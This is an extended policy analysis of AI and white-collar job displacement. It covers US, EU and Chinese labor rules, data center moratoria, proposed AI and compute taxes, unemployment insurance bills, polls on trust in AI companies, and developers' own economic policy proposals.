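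Laws on AI in hiring mostly require disclosure or testing. Connecticut makes employers tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer that passes the audit can keep using the tool.

The European Union goes further. Since 2018 its data protection law has generally given people the right not to be subject to important decisions made by software alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI used to hire, promote or dismiss people, including human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. A separate directive requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a gig worker or close their account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. As in California,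 an employer that follows these rules can still replace workers with AI.

### Dismissals in China

China has gone further in limiting dismissals themselves, through its ordinary employment law. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authority publicized the case of a man who collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. Chinese law lets employers end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it could not pass the risk on to the worker.

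The decision makes it more expensive to replace existing staff. Severance in China is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and a worker who is unlawfully dismissed can claim double, or 20 months' pay instead of ten after ten years of service. A published case guides other arbitrators but does not bind them, and employers can still negotiate departures or retrain people for other jobs.

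The rule could slow the use of AI where it would replace current employees. It does nothing for people looking for a first job, and could make one harder to find if employers hesitate to hire anyone they may not be able to dismiss later. It also does not affect AI training, which the Chinese government supports along with the wider use of AI in the economy.

### Data center moratoria

A moratorium on new data centers is the only measure in the table that would directly slow the training of new models. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a national moratorium in March 2026, but Congress has not passed it. State and local versions include New York's one-year moratorium and the bans that towns approved in November.

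A moratorium on new data centers would limit both the training of models and their use by customers, because developers use the same kinds of chips for both. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its computing power for customers and 40 percent for research and training. If customer demand grows by half and the company cannot expand, serving all of it would take 90 percent and leave 10 percent for research and training. The company could choose to accept that cut, or it could protect its research by raising prices or turning customers away.

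A national moratorium on new data centers might have little effect for the first few months and more as demand outgrew the existing buildings. Existing data centers would keep running, and their owners could install faster chips as long as the buildings had enough power and cooling. More efficient training methods would also let developers do more with the same capacity.

Local bans on data centers would slow training only if so many places adopted them that companies ran short of sites with enough electricity. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but developers could still build abroad. The moratorium could then slow progress in the United States but increase training in countries where American inspectors have no authority.

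A moratorium is also an indirect way to protect jobs. Running the accounting firm's existing agents takes much less computing power than training their successors. The firm might pay more to run its agents during a shortage of computing power, but it would probably not go back to hiring graduates unless the price rose a great deal.

### Expanding unemployment insurance

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published the most detailed of these compensation proposals on October 23, 2026, less than two weeks before the midterms. His draft bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely between states, and cover more kinds of workers. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), it would double the length of benefits to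 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped.

The extension uses an automatic trigger like the one Hall wants, except that the government would pay. It has the same weakness as any trigger tied to total unemployment. However, people who lose their jobs would not have to prove that AI was responsible, so the extra weeks would also help in an ordinary recession.

Another part of the bill, a program called Transition Wages, does depend on why workers lost their jobs. It would support those displaced by AI while they study or retrain for better-paid jobs. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, and a worker whose employer blamed the economy might struggle to show that AI was the cause.

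The draft also includes a jobseeker's allowance for people whom regular insurance misses, such as gig workers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) does not mention new graduates, but they are an obvious group to include. If the allowance required no past wages, it would help the accounting graduates more than any other measure in the table.

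More generous benefits would not directly slow the training or use of AI. They could make automation easier to accept, which is why Sterri and Skjelbred would prefer not to introduce them too early. Alongside the bill, Wyden proposed a tax on data centers to help fund support for workers, which could affect developers' costs.

The bill has a better chance of becoming law than it did in October, because Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, is a co-sponsor. Trump could still veto it.

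### States against the federal government

Most of the American laws on AI at work come from states, and Congress could override them. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but Republican lawmakers tried again to override state AI laws that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The following month, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

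A bipartisan attempt followed in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would suspend state laws "related to AI development" for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). It would also require employers to disclose when AI is a substantial factor in certain mass layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an article supporting the draft.

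California's workplace laws might survive the bipartisan AI draft's three-year preemption of state laws, because they regulate how employers use AI rather than how companies develop it. State safety rules for developers would be more at risk. The draft would give workers more information about layoffs but limit how states can regulate the training of dangerous models. It includes federal measures against catastrophic risks, but one safety group said they did too little (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

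Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). In late September, Trump announced that leading technology executives had signed a voluntary accord to police their own AI development. Newsom signed the California laws the next day and said that states had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership" (Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). Newsom leaves office in January, when the new Congress meets and companies in California begin filing notices under SB 951.

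## How taxes on AI would work

Many bills to help displaced workers would raise the money by taxing AI. Governments also have reason to tax AI to protect their own revenue. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, as Ramzanali notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a survey of possible designs. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of software and chips, the economy could grow while tax revenue shrinks.

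### One graduate and one AI system

Suppose the accounting firm can hire a graduate for $60,000 a year, or rent an AI system that does the work equally well for the same price. The graduate is single and has no other income. These are the federal taxes at 2026 rates.

| | Graduate | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or rent | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $4,590 | $0 |
| **Total cost to the firm** | **$64,590** | **$60,000** |
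| Worker's payroll tax | $4,590 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax | about $5,020 | $0 |
| **Total federal tax on the work** | **about $14,200** | **$0** |

The firm saves $4,590 by choosing the AI system, although the system is no better. The government loses about $14,200 a year unless the graduate finds other work. She would have taken home about $50,400. If nobody taxed her wages, she could work for that amount, be just as well off, and cost the firm almost $10,000 less than the AI system.

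The government gets some of the money back because the developer's own employees pay tax on their wages. The developer would also owe corporate income tax if it made a profit, but Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable.

Taxes on the graduate come to 22 percent of what the firm spends on her. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that, across the whole economy, the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and the returns on equipment and software at about 5 percent. The gap is probably still about that wide, because a 2025 law made permanent the main tax break responsible for the lower rate.

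That tax break is full expensing, which lets a business deduct the whole price of equipment in the year it buys it. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a firm that pays $500,000 for a machine over ten years with one that pays an employee the same amount. At the 21 percent corporate rate, each firm eventually saves $105,000 in tax. The firm with the machine saves it all in the first year, while the firm with the employee saves $10,500 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, having the money early is worth about $20,000. A firm that rents AI by the month deducts the rent as it pays it, just like wages. The tax break goes to whoever buys the chips, and benefits the renting firm only through lower prices.

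The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects the claim that the tax code favors capital over labor. Whether it does depends partly on which taxes and benefits are counted. Shareholders may pay tax on dividends after the company has paid tax on its profits, and workers who pay payroll tax earn a right to Social Security.

The loss of revenue would be modest at first. If the 3.3 million people in Hall's threshold all lost jobs like this graduate's, the government would lose about $47 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of its revenue, and would also have to pay their benefits. A fiscal crisis would require much more displacement.

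### Who would pay

The company that sends a tax to the government may not bear the cost. A developer that owes 2 percent on its sales can raise its prices by 2 percent so that its customers pay the tax. If those customers would switch to an untaxed competitor, the developer has to accept a lower profit.

| Tax | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid it | Open-weight models |
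|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Seller of AI access | Customers, unless they can switch | Redefine a token | Escape if users run them on their own computers |
| AI revenue tax | AI seller | Customers, unless they can switch | Sell AI as part of another product | Escape if the developer gives them away |
| Data center excise | Data center operator | AI companies and their customers | Use data centers abroad | Taxed in large data centers |
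| Automation tax | Employer | Its owners, customers and remaining staff | Stop hiring instead of dismissing people | Taxed like any other model |
| Higher corporate income tax | Profitable corporations | Mostly shareholders | Report profits in low-tax countries | Taxed through users' profits |
| Public shares | Large AI companies | Existing shareholders | Stay small or move abroad | Covered if the developer is large enough |

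A token tax looks easy to collect because developers already count tokens to bill their customers. But Wamhoff and colleagues warn that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts in ChatGPT and Claude. If the tax were a fixed amount per token, a developer could halve its tax bill by making each token cover twice as much text. Taxing the price of the tokens would avoid this, since customers would still pay the same for the same work.

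A revenue tax has a different weakness, which is that companies have a reason to understate how much of their revenue comes from AI. A company that sells office software with a built-in AI assistant for $30 a month must decide how much of the $30 is for AI, and it would owe less tax if it chose a smaller amount.

A tax on employers that automate is the most direct response to displacement. It would be fairly simple to apply to a call center that replaces its staff with chatbots. But Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a law firm might hire fewer new lawyers instead, and that a new company could use machines from the start and have no workers to replace. The law firm would probably owe nothing, because it dismissed no one.

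Open-weight models are a problem for any tax on AI sales because a firm can download one and run it on its own computers without buying tokens. A high token tax would therefore push customers toward these models.

A tax on electricity would cover much of this use, and Virginia already taxes the electricity that data centers consume. Since July 2026 it has charged their operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to a statewide total of $600 million a year, as Wingfield reports in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). At that rate, the operator of a data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment.

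### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay a percentage of the value of their tokens or a percentage of their AI revenue, including some sales to related companies, whichever is higher. The rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar said in The New York Times' *The A.I. Token Tax* that charging the higher amount stops companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token.

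Most companies would pay the tax on revenue, although people call it a token tax. The revenue rate is 1.5 times the token rate, so the token calculation comes out higher only if a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. That might happen at a company that gives away a lot of free use.

The starting tax rates apply while unemployment is at 5 percent or less, and they increase when unemployment is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by PRIA, a firm that tracks legislation. Unlike the usual unemployment rate, U-4 includes people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none for them.

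The example below uses an imaginary company with $10 billion in token value and $12 billion in AI revenue. The rates at 8 percent unemployment are invented to show how the mechanism works.

| | Unemployment at 4.5% | Unemployment at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Token rate | 2% | 6% (invented) |
| Revenue rate | 3% | 9% (invented) |
| Token calculation | $200 million | $600 million |
| Revenue calculation | $360 million | $1,080 million |
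| **Tax due** | **$360 million** | **$1,080 million** |

The company's tax triples even though it sells no more AI than before. In an ordinary recession, the tax could rise just as the company's customers were cutting back.

For open-weight models, the bill would instead tax the company that runs the model, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). If the accounting firm ran its agents on an open-weight model, it could say that the model improves its audits and that a slow economy explains the hiring freeze. If it rented agents from a large developer, the developer would owe the tax whatever the firm's reasons for using them. The bill might therefore encourage firms that want to automate quietly to use open-weight models.

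The revenue would pay for the jobs program, run by a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children. PRIA's summary lists conditions for these jobs, including at least 30 hours a week, good health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Casar prefers the jobs program to a small universal basic income, which he told The New York Times he finds "dystopic".

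If each of these jobs cost $100,000 a year, the imaginary company's tax would pay for 3,600 of them at the starting rates and 10,800 at the higher, invented rates. Employing 3.3 million people would cost $330 billion a year, about what 300 such companies would pay at the higher rates. The program could help some displaced workers, but it could not employ most of them unless AI revenue or the tax rate were far higher.

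### Kelly's and Wyden's alternatives

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and possible presidential candidate, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. It would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into a fund for training, small businesses and unemployment benefits, which would replace at least 75 percent of a worker's former wages for 26 weeks.

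The advertising tax would raise money from companies such as Google and Meta even if AI developers made no profit. That makes Kelly's revenue more dependable than Casar's, though advertising has little to do with displacement. The Treasury would also lend the fund $30 billion at the start. For someone who had earned $60,000, the full benefit would be $22,500. If the fund had to pay the whole benefit, $30 billion would cover about 1.3 million people, less than half the number in Hall's threshold.

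Senator Ron Wyden's tax package, proposed alongside his unemployment insurance bill, focuses on data centers. According to the Senate Finance Committee, it would end full expensing, research credits and some other tax breaks for data centers, and add an excise tax on their operators. An earlier outline, Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), suggested a "low single-digit rate" on gross receipts (a data center's revenue before expenses).

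Many AI companies use their own data centers and have no receipts from them. Under the outline, the government would tax the largest operators on at least their costs plus a profit margin. As an invented example, suppose a developer's data center costs $3 billion a year, the margin is 10 percent and the tax rate is 3 percent. The developer would pay 3 percent of $3.3 billion, or $99 million, even if it used the whole data center to train its next model. A tax on AI sales would not apply directly to that training.

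Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, objects that a tax on revenue can exceed a company's profit. A data center with $100 million in revenue and $2 million in profit would owe $3 million at a 3 percent rate. It could raise its prices to cover the tax, unless its customers could easily switch to another provider.

Taxing data centers might push them abroad. Wyden's staff would tax data centers in space but left open how to treat foreign ones that serve American customers. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, warn that the plan could drive investment overseas, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

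### Taking shares instead of cash

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to give half of their equity to a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, which is the roughly $1,000 per American that Sanders has promised.

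A company with 100 million shares could do this by issuing another 100 million to the fund. This would use no cash, so the company could keep spending as much on training, but existing investors' stake would fall by half. Smaller companies would owe the same tax once they grew large enough, so investors would probably pay less for their shares.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Alaska built the fund with oil money but has spread it across many kinds of investment, whereas Sanders's fund would begin with shares in one industry. If AI companies lost half their value, the payment from Sanders's fund would fall to about $500.

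### Taxing profits or tokens

Leicht and Ball chose a higher corporate income tax rather than a token tax to help pay for their subsidy for junior jobs. Many economists would agree, because a token tax can lead firms to work less efficiently. Suppose AI can do a piece of audit work for $100, and the next best method costs $105. A 10 percent token tax raises the price of the AI to $110, so the firm switches to the other method. The work now costs $5 more and the government collects nothing. Under a tax on profits, the firm could use the cheaper method and the government would collect a share of the gain.

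Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* calls a tax on computing power about as bad as a tax can be by economists' usual standards. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

A profits tax may not discourage investment in AI if companies can deduct the full cost at once. Suppose a profitable company spends $100 million on chips and earns $110 million from them a year later. At a 21 percent tax rate, the deduction reduces the after-tax cost to $79 million, and the tax reduces the earnings to $86.9 million. At 30 percent, the figures are $70 million and $77 million, so the company earns a 10 percent return at either rate.

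This also means that a profits tax does little to protect jobs. Suppose the $105 method is hiring a graduate. At the tax rates in the earlier example, about $23 of that is federal tax, so her work costs society only $82. Without a token tax, the firm would choose the $100 AI system, even though it costs society more. A token tax could correct this, but it would also fall on a laboratory that uses AI to search for new drugs without replacing anyone. Leicht and Ball's subsidy would lower the cost of hiring the graduate without making AI more expensive for the laboratory.

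Casar replies in the same interview that a tax on AI brings in more money as unemployment grows, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. He is right that a profits tax would collect little from developers that lose money, though it would reach the profitable companies that sell them chips and computing power. But revenue from AI sales may not rise with unemployment either. If the price of AI fell by 90 percent and customers used five times as much, revenue would fall by half, even if the extra use had replaced many workers.

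Leddy reports that Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, of Brookings, think a special tax on AI would slow adoption without raising enough to fix the government's finances, and that Congress should change how it taxes capital in general. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, think any fixed policy is too fragile, because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. Casar's rising rate is more flexible, but unemployment alone cannot show whether AI is mostly replacing workers or mostly helping them.

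### Effects on training and on the government

At the proposed rates, none of these taxes would slow frontier training much. A company that lost full expensing on $10 billion of chips could still deduct the cost over, say, five years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the delay would cost it about $290 million, or 3 percent of the price. The largest technology companies were on course to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026, and Wyden's staff expected construction to continue.

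A much higher tax on computing power could slow AI training. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible option for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that governments should help workers adjust and leave AI development alone.

A tax on AI sales could slow the wrong kind of automation. It would make agents more expensive for accounting firms, but a developer would not pay it on agents used for its own research, because it would not be selling them. A high enough tax could protect some office jobs while developers continued to automate AI research, though lower revenue would leave them less to spend on it.

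Taxes could also make the government depend on AI companies. Suppose Casar's program employed 500,000 people, and Congress considered a pause in AI development that would cut AI revenue by a fifth. Unless lawmakers found other money, 100,000 of them would lose their jobs. Sanders's payments could turn voters against a pause too, although the fund's voting shares might let the government tell companies to slow down.

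American states had a similar conflict of interest over tobacco. In 1998 most of them settled lawsuits against cigarette companies in return for yearly payments, which many came to rely on. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states then asked the court to reduce the bond.

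## Whether the public trusts AI developers

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, but most have little confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Some developers have warned that AI could take people's jobs and have proposed ways to help those who lose them. Whether people believe these companies also matters for safety, because much of what the public hears about dangerous models comes from the firms that build them.

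### What pollsters asked

Surveys published in 2026 measured trust in different ways. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about companies in general. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask specifically about AI companies for a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults about nine named executives, according to Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026).

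| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% "not too much" or "none" | 59% in August 2024 |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" | 31% in 2025 |
| Anthropic | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, late 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% | First survey |
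| CNBC and Generation Lab | Over 1,000 adults aged 18–34, summer 2026 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | 69% don't trust Sam Altman | Not reported |

Gallup and Anthropic asked different questions, so the gap between Gallup's 27 percent and Anthropic's 15 percent does not mean that trust fell. Someone answering Gallup may have been thinking of her bank or her employer. It also takes more trust to let a company decide how a technology develops than to expect it to behave responsibly.

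Trust has not clearly collapsed. Pew's figure did not change in 18 months, and Gallup's fell by four points but remains above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The sharpest change was among people aged 18 to 29. In one year, the share who trust businesses fell from 30 to 20 percent, while the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. Fear for their careers may have made them more suspicious of business, but totals for the whole age group do not show whether the people who became more worried were the ones who lost trust.

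Trust has also become more partisan. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios's annual poll with Harris (Axios, 2026).

The same poll ranked Anthropic 15th among the 100 most visible companies in America. Yet about three quarters of the young adults in the CNBC survey said they did not trust its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). This may partly be because the Harris Poll (2026) has people rate only companies they are familiar with, whereas many young adults may never have heard of Amodei and would naturally say they don't trust a stranger who runs an AI company. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked about six AI companies by name, most respondents did not know enough to tell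 them apart.

### Using a product without trusting its maker

People can find a chatbot useful and still distrust the company that makes it. Pew found that the share of Americans who interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27 percent in August 2024 to 36 percent in February 2026, while confidence in companies did not change. Among chatbot users, 61 percent said the tools made them more productive, but only 36 percent enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount.

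Growing use of AI products is poor evidence that their developers are safe from a backlash. A graduate who cannot find an accounting job might use ChatGPT every day to write applications. She would look like a satisfied customer in OpenAI's usage figures, but she might still vote for a candidate who promised to tax the company.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans are souring on AI even as they find more reasons to use it. Distrust is concentrated in the English-speaking developed world, and trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market Morning Consult tracks, so American opinion is a poor guide to how voters in Asia or South America would react to the same companies.

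Opinions of AI are less negative than opinions of AI companies, and less stable. In October 2026, 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45 percent unfavorably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). A month earlier, unfavorable views had led by nine points.

### Amodei's warning and its revisions

The best-known warning about jobs came in May 2025, when Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. He gave the interview on the same day that he promoted his company's newest models on stage. He said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and that AI producers had a duty to be honest about it.

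A year later Amodei sounded more hopeful. At a briefing for the financial industry in May 2026, he suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent would grow to fill people's time. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, cheaper audits could keep the accounting firm's graduates busy. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, so the economy might not adjust smoothly.

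Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, offered two explanations for the change. Amodei might have learned from the evidence, or his gloomy message might have become too damaging while his company was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Altman made a similar retreat that month, saying he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would be gone by then. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

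In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called significant and enduring job loss "a decent possibility". In July, his company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which Fortune (2026) presented as a rebuttal. The two statements are compatible, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030. But a worker who hears both from the same company could reasonably wonder which one to plan for.

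In September, Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption, as Jassem (2026) reported in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. Losing one in five of all white-collar jobs could be a larger loss than losing half of the entry-level ones. If a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, half of those is only a tenth of the total.

### Candor, fear and advertising

Amodei argues for speaking out because he thinks people who know what is coming can prepare for it. He believes people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern shows democratic accountability working as it should. He rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing".

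Critics have answered that he is hyping his product, since telling employers that AI can replace half of their junior staff is also a sales pitch. Even a sincere warning may cause harm. A student could abandon accounting because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and a firm could freeze hiring before the technology is ready.

In the 2025 interview, Amodei also suggested that about 3 percent of AI revenue might go to the government for redistribution, and conceded that this was against his economic interest. This is a partial defense, because a company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to predict mass unemployment and invite a tax. Still, a sincere warning can also be good advertising, and a listener who is already suspicious can find a selfish motive for whatever an executive says, taking pessimism as a way to make the product sound powerful and optimism as a way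 to reassure regulators before a share sale.

The polls provide little evidence that the warnings had a large effect on trust in either direction. Pew's two surveys, one before May 2025 and one after, had the same results. The surveys could have missed an effect, though, because many respondents never heard the warning and other events could have offset its impact. Amodei's rating among young adults was a little worse than Altman's, but both men had predicted job losses, so comparing them does not show whether the warnings affected trust.

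An experiment would be more informative. Battiston and colleagues' experiment used a fictional politician and measured views on policy, not trust in a company. To measure trust, researchers would have to show some people a developer's warning and others a reassuring statement from the same developer, then ask both groups whether they believed the company on other subjects.

### What the companies offer

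Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine kinds of policy from outside economists and other experts, grouped by how severe the disruption might become. In nearly every scenario, governments might pay employers to train workers (one proposal is $10,000 a year), reward firms that retrain their staff, close corporate tax loopholes and approve data centers and power lines faster. If job losses were moderate, they might add special assistance for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or tokens. In the most severe scenarios, they might tax consumption or business wealth, or create public funds that own stakes in AI.

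Anthropic said these were not necessarily its own positions. Faster permits would help the company directly, while a token tax would reduce its revenue. The special assistance would start at about $700 million a year and could grow as more workers are displaced. The starting amount is about $210 for each of the 3.3 million people in Hall's threshold.

OpenAI followed in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to improve them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists proposals for a public wealth fund, safety-net programs that respond quickly and faster development of the electric grid. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* adds a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a tax on robots. By June, OpenAI had received more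 than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treated OpenAI's policy paper as an advertisement, published while the company faced stronger competition and an upcoming share sale.

### Why Hall expects the offers to fail

Hall objects first that the major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers occupied factories and the populist Huey Long threatened something more radical. His second objection concerns legitimacy. When the companies responsible for a disruption also design the remedy, and hope to keep their position afterward, he thinks the public will treat it as an opening offer in a negotiation that has not begun. Finally, he expects demands to escalate, so that by the time many people have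 lost their jobs, a shorter work week and a wealth fund will seem small next to banning AI in whole industries or breaking up the largest developers.

The historical pattern has exceptions outside the United States. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions from above, and they lasted. But he did it to weaken a growing socialist party, and his government could pass the laws, while Anthropic and OpenAI can only recommend such laws.

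Hall's prediction of escalation looks partly right so far. Casar's bill would tax AI revenue starting at 3 percent, the rate Amodei floated a year earlier, and OpenAI and the president of the United Auto Workers both want a 32-hour week. On these points the companies anticipated their critics' demands. But Sanders wants half of the companies' equity, and he demanded it while unemployment was still low.

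The best reply to Hall is that an offer can be useful even if it settles nothing. He himself believes that governments in a crisis use whatever ideas are at hand, so having detailed ones ready helps. A month after his essay, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* similar to what he advised. It proposes better government statistics and rules requiring AI developers to report how customers use their models, and it ties policies to the unemployment rate.

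At around 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support giving Americans investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and helping people who have to take lower-paid work. At around 10 percent, it would support extending unemployment benefits automatically and making monthly payments to some people who don't qualify for them, including new workers who have searched for a job without success, such as the accounting graduates. It would also support regulating how fast firms replace workers, if every firm had to comply. For unemployment above the worst levels in history, it lists possible measures such as a basic income and taxes on AI use, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them.

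The framework addresses Hall's complaint about timing better than his complaint about legitimacy. Its middle level also begins late. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026 and would reach Hall's threshold for a backlash at 6 percent, but the stronger measures would not begin until about 10 million more people were out of work than in November. A company's promise to support a future law is also not binding. Anthropic did immediately commit an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*. Research could improve the measurements Hall wants, but it does not provide income to people who lose their jobs.

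### Political spending

A company's election spending can show which of its proposals it is willing to fight for. In 2026 the AI industry funded opposing sides, mostly in disputes over how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules instead of strict state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. AI executives and companies gave another $42 million to Trump's main political fund, according to Legum and Crosby's count.

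The first two amounts are early pledges and gifts, not totals for the election, but they show that voters cannot treat "the AI industry" as one political actor.

Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a New York candidate for the House who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Hall observed in May that Bores's economic proposals were milder than those OpenAI and Anthropic had floated. The fight was about safety regulation, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives separately from the company. Even so, a voter could reasonably doubt OpenAI's generous plans for workers when its president helps fund a campaign against a candidate whose proposals are more moderate.

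### Whether distrust spreads to safety

In his June essay, Amodei also asks the government to require outside testing of the most capable models. Qualified testers would check for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not for job loss. The government could block a model that failed.

Distrust could make such a law more popular, because people who do not believe a developer's own safety results have a reason to want independent ones. It could also make the law harder to pass. Someone who thinks the forecast about office jobs was advertising may decide that a warning about biological weapons is also advertising, or that the company wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

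In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical AI regulations and asked which they preferred. Each proposal favored either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each one on people's choices.

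The public cares more about the aim of regulation than about who carries it out. People chose proposals that favored safety about 56 percent of the time and those that favored innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. The gap between government oversight and self-regulation was only about three points. American, British, German and Chinese respondents preferred government oversight, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

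Support for regulating AI was not significantly related to trust in technology firms. Similarly, in Anthropic's survey, people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did, but 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 percent of all respondents. Developers would probably still face demands for oversight if they regained the public's trust, and losing more trust might not increase those demands much.

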